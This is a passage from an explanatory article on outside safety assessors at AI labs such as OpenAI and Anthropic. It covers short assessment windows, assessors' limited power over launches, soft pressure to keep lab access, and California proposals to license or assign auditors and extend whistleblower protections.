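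The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had the same difficulty. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's.

A six-week study also covers only about 12 per cent of the year, so it misses faults that appear in the other 46 weeks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Even a quarterly report would come too late for a launch that is only days away.

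An assessor who hears about the nine runs in time still can't postpone that launch. Under the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have described, assessors can investigate, publish and, in Transluce's case, appeal to a board committee, but the company decides whether to launch. Having assessors also doesn't give the engineer three free days, and it may make her colleagues less careful if they assume that METR would have found anything serious.

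Outside assessors also have to consider whether a lab will invite them back. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the labs", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Moving the work outside the company therefore weakens the pressure that employees feel over their jobs but doesn't remove it, because assessors still fear losing access. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, helps only partly, because an organisation that studies the newest models needs access to them. Anthropic requires its assessors to hold no shares in the company and receive no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, but the company still chooses them.

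In California, a panel of four experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended on 18 November that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or lack technical expertise. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting labs choose their own. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom had already ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

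Having the state assign auditors would deal with the soft pressure most directly, since an auditor could no longer lose the next contract with the same lab over a harsh report. But the assigned auditors might not know the company's systems and would need weeks to learn them. The state could reduce this delay by assigning the same team for several years, though the team may then grow friendly with the people it checks.

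The panel also recommended extending California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. This would help people like the dismissed researchers, who may know more about a lab's safety work than any visiting assessor. It would help the engineer less, because she is a current employee and her protection under SB 53 would still depend on whether safety counts as part of her job.
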